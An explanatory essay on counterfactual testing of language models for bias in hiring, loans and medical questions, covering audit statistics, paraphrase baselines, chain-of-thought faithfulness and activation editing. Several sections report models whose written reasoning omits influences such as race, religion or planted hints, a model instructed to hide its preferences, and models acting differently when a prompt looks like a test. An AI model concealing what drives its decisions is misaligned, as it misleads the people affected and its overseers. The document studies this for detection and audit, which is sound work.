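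### Why text is harder than a form

The lender's form had three features, but a letter has no fixed list of features. The analyst could treat every word as a feature, but few applicants care how a word like "since" affected their chances. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead change whole concepts, such as a job candidate's age or a patient's symptoms, because models' explanations usually refer to concepts. They use a second language model to list the concepts in each question and suggest other values for them, so the list might well differ if they used a different model.

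An edit to text also changes several things at once. To make an applicant female, the analyst can replace "he" with "she", change the first name, or add the word "female" to a job title. A new first name may also suggest a different age or social class. Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* (2026) that "the effect of gender" on a language model is therefore not a single well-defined quantity. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on hiring decisions with several sets of edits that signalled gender in different ways. In four of these tests, women had an advantage of 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, although the tests also used different numbers of résumés.

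A language model's decision can also differ between runs, because the model normally picks each word partly at random. Researchers often set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable word. This makes tests easier to repeat, but it hides how close a decision was. At this setting, a model that would otherwise approve a letter 51 per cent of the time gives the same result as one that would approve it 99 per cent of the time.

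Models that take a series of actions are even harder to test. Suppose the lender's model can search for the applicant online and request documents before it decides. A different name may lead to different search results, and then everything the model reads afterwards may differ. If the decision changes, the name affected at least one step, but the analyst doesn't know which. The analyst could supply the same search results each time, but that would test a simpler task than the one the model performs. In nearly all the experiments below, the model gives a single answer, so they provide little evidence about such systems.

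### Designing a fair test

The basic design comes from studies of human employers, in which researchers send out pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the name. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls this the gold standard for showing discrimination, but notes that writing dozens of matched résumés for each type of job is expensive, especially if a company has to repeat the test whenever it retrains its model. The paper instead uses language models to write the résumés, changing one demographic trait at a time.

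Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave language models 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job adverts. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a "yes", c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and N the number of pairs. Then

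gap = (b − c) / N

For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Changing the name altered the decision in 1,396 pairs, and in almost a third of those it was the Black-named candidate who benefited. To check whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain, Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

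Here the result is about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

An applicant who gets a different decision under a different name can't tell from that alone whether they have found discrimination or have a borderline application that almost any edit would have flipped. Yang and colleagues showed how easily the two can be confused when they tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 questions about patients. Swapping each patient's gender changed 14.9 per cent of the answers, while merely paraphrasing one sentence in each original question changed 14.1 per cent.

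They conclude that every such test needs a comparison with harmless rewording. In their version, a language model rewrites the text while changing about as many words as the targeted edit did. They then calculate, for each question,

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

where pᵢ is the original text, pᵢ′ the text with the targeted edit and pᵢ″ the harmless rewording. The distance d measures how far the model's answer probabilities moved. This is more sensitive than counting changed answers, because it registers a fall from 95 to 85 per cent confidence even though the answer stays the same. If the average Δ is clearly above zero, the targeted edit did more than rewording does.

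Yang and colleagues applied this to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Of 120 tests, 5 were significant, while chance alone would produce about six at a 5 per cent threshold.

This does not show that the models are unbiased, however. Harmless rewording might flip 14 per cent of a lender's decisions, half in each direction, while changing men to women also flips 14 per cent, all from approval to rejection. The amount of change is the same, but the second result is serious discrimination. A fair test therefore has to record the direction of each change. Yang and colleagues did this for a model that guesses people's occupations from short biographies and found a small but clear gender bias. Gao and colleagues' gap also accounts for direction, since random flips largely cancel out over thousands of pairs.

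### How much wording matters

Researchers disagree about how sensitive language models are to wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites Sclar and colleagues (2023), among others, for the view that phrasing and formatting can substantially change a model's test scores. In one case, labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four models.

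Hua and colleagues blame much of the variation in accuracy between question formats on scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of checking its written answer. Others search the answer for an exact phrase and mark a correct synonym as wrong. Hua and colleagues gave seven models from 2024 and early 2025 the same questions in 12 formats. On one science test, the accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent with the usual scoring. When another language model judged whether the answers were right, Gemma 2 scored about 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point across the formats.

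This is convincing for test scores but less reassuring for somebody who wants to explain one decision. Hua and colleagues also had people check a sample of answers. For 27 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 12 formats changed whether the answer was right, and on a set of very hard science questions the figure was 48 per cent. A model can have the same accuracy in every format and still get different questions right. Hua and colleagues' claim that average performance is stable is therefore compatible with Yang and colleagues' claim that a single changed answer proves little.

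To explain one rejection, an analyst should therefore run the original letter many times, along with several rewordings that keep its meaning and several versions of the edit. This takes only a few dozen queries. If the model approves 1 of 20 reworded letters but 18 of 20 letters with a different name, the name almost certainly mattered.

### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had language models decide whether to interview job candidates. They used real résumés but changed the names to signal race and gender. They also told the models not to discriminate, and averaged the results across four different instructions. With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and the racial gaps were small.

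They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the racial gaps favoured Black candidates, and the smaller gender gaps favoured women.

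Some changes had effects that would have been hard to predict. When Karvonen and Marks asked the three commercial models to reason before deciding, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when they added an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent. For that test they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everybody, with an older version. They also suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the direction of the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted those statements.

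Gao and colleagues' 2026 audit covers 14 models released up to April 2026. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for five of them. A positive gap means the model favoured White or male candidates.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
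| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black candidates and none significantly favoured White candidates, though two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the newest, had no significant gap of either kind. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from before 2024, so they have little evidence about the earlier generation.

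Gemini 2.5 Flash had a racial gap of 0.37 points in one study and at least 6 in the other. Gao and colleagues named the employer and the location, but they didn't describe the employer's culture, and they used different résumés. They also switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models, which could matter a lot given what Karvonen and Marks found. A company that wants to know how its hiring system behaves has to test that system with its own prompt and settings.

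Both studies test only traits that the researchers thought of. Arcuschin and colleagues try to find others automatically. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests concepts that might affect the decision. Another writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the concept and one that plays it down, and a third rejects edits that change anything else. This check removed 42 per cent of the concepts, so a model asked to change one thing often changes others as well.

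The tests covered seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. They showed the familiar effects of race and gender, and some effects that nobody had looked for. Two Gemma models' loan approval rates rose by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points when the application was in a formal tone. An applicant might like to know that, but an ordinary response curve would not reveal it, because tone isn't a field on the application form. The method still misses any concept that the first model doesn't suggest.

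### Checking the model's stated reasons

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Changing the input is a way to check whether that chain of thought fully explains the decision. If an edit changes the decision but the edited detail appears nowhere in the chain of thought, the explanation is incomplete.

Karvonen and Marks tested Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. They examined the 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal flipped the decision. Neither race nor gender appeared as a factor in the model's reasoning for any of them.

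Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar case with loans, in which adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed a decision by Claude Sonnet 4. The model's reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other, without citing religion in either. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When religion changed the decision, the reasoning cited it in only 12.4 per cent of cases.

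To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide that it was doing so. The method detected 85 per cent of these hidden preferences. It is less good at judging whether a model is open about what influences its decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast often writes that an applicant's background is irrelevant, and under their definition this counts as citing the background. A model could therefore pass the test by denying a real influence.

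#### Comparing effects with explanations

Matton and colleagues turn the comparison into a score. They measure the effect of a concept by how much the model's answers change when they edit it:

CE = average over edits of Σ_y P′(y) · log(P′(y) / P(y))

P(y) is the probability of answer y before the edit, and P′(y) is the probability after it. If a model picks each of two candidates half the time, and an edit changes this to 90 and 10 per cent, the effect is 0.37. The faithfulness score is the correlation between a concept's effect and how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. It is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts with large effects.

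One test question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a library's bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The question asks who is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and its explanations gave the ambiguity of the men's actions as the reason.

| Concept | Effect on GPT-4o's answer | Share of explanations citing it |
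|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

When Matton and colleagues removed mention of the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often named the man who asked for help. This hardly made the question less ambiguous, but the model became much less cautious. The researchers attribute its caution to safety training, which teaches models to avoid answers that could be prejudiced.

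An edit can change both the concept the analyst had in mind and whether the model treats the situation as a test. This may have happened here, because the question comes from a set designed to test for prejudice and no longer looks like such a test without the men's wealth. Similarly, a bare résumé with a distinctive name could look more like a test than one in a detailed, realistic hiring prompt. Comparing the decisions can't separate this effect from the effect of the details themselves.

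On 30 questions about social bias, the faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. It would be surprising if the oldest model gave the most faithful explanations, and the data don't establish that it did. On the social questions, for example, the 90 per cent intervals overlap widely, running from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. A larger sample would have been expensive because each question took 50 runs per version.

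#### Adding hints

Another way to check a model's reasoning is to add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models followed the cues and wrote reasons that never mentioned them. Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

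Young tested 12 models with openly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In one hint, a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and in another, the model had supposedly chosen it before. The five hints that added text led models to switch to the suggested answer 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 per cent of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

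These percentages depend heavily on the method. Several researchers have now tested DeepSeek-R1:

| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Share of cases in which it acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Chua and Evans (2025), *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* | 59% |
| Young, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young, with keywords and a panel of three models | 94.8% |

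The first three tests worded the hints differently, which could explain much of the variation. The last two applied different judging methods to the same answers. In Young's figures, the ranking of the models changes with the method, although he writes that it stays stable. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh of the twelve when Claude is the judge and first under the other method, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. Comparisons within one test are more informative. Chua and Evans found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the cue's influence only 7 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

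Some of the answers that changed without the model mentioning the hint may also have changed for unrelated reasons, since each condition ran only once. Young's data allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. One of the six hints added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and answers changed to it 186 times. With the hint about the model's previous choice, answers changed to the hinted one 650 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in just 35.5 per cent of those cases, the lowest rate of any hint. If 186 of the 650 changes would have happened anyway, the models were right not to mention the hint in those cases, and the true rate is closer to 50 per cent, which still leaves many real omissions.

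By a rough keyword count, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time and their final answers about 28.6 per cent, so people who see only the final answer learn much less. Young interprets this gap as the models suppressing what they know. But the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning, whether or not it concerns the hint.

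Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. It reports that reasoning models are generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

#### Explanations that omit something but still help

An explanation can leave out an influence and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help somebody predict what the model will do with a similar input. This is close to the test that Hase and Bansal gave their students. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran such a test with people and with language models as judges. The explanations helped both predict better, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers had altered the questions.

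The loan model's written explanation might help an applicant predict how lower debt would affect the decision, but omit that their religion mattered. The explanation will look excellent if the altered questions change only the applicant's finances.

### Looking inside the model

Changing inputs can show that a concept affects a decision without showing how the model uses it. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. Some candidates had attended Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others had attended Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. Models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. But a college also suggests prestige and region, so this experiment can't establish that the models were responding to race.

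Karvonen and Marks therefore examined activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They took a separate set of short, artificial texts about Black and White people, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction u that separates the two groups. They did the same for gender. While the model read a résumé, they changed each activation v to

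v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − m) · u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v extends along the direction u, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages are 2 and 4, every candidate's value along u is set to 3, and the components at right angles to u stay the same.

The edit substantially reduced the gap between the colleges, even though the texts used to find the direction signalled race in other ways. This is good evidence that the models treated the colleges partly as a sign of race, but not proof, because the direction may also capture other differences between the two sets of texts. Instructions not to discriminate had failed, but the edit brought the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in all the tests, and usually below 1.

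The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. In early trials, a simpler version that set the direction to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks also cite Nguyen and Tan (2025), who tried to remove racial bias from two other models in a related way. Their method only about halved the bias and didn't generalize well to differently worded prompts.

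Outsiders can't use these methods on a model whose weights are secret, so Karvonen and Marks could test the edit only on open models, not on GPT-4o or Claude. Even with the weights, the results are hard to understand. Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, notes that researchers can trace a model's internal computation exactly, but nobody can follow billions of small steps, so someone has to group them into concepts first. Choosing those groups is the same problem as deciding what counts as a feature in a letter. Karvonen and Marks also relied on input changes to find the gaps and to check that their edit had closed them.
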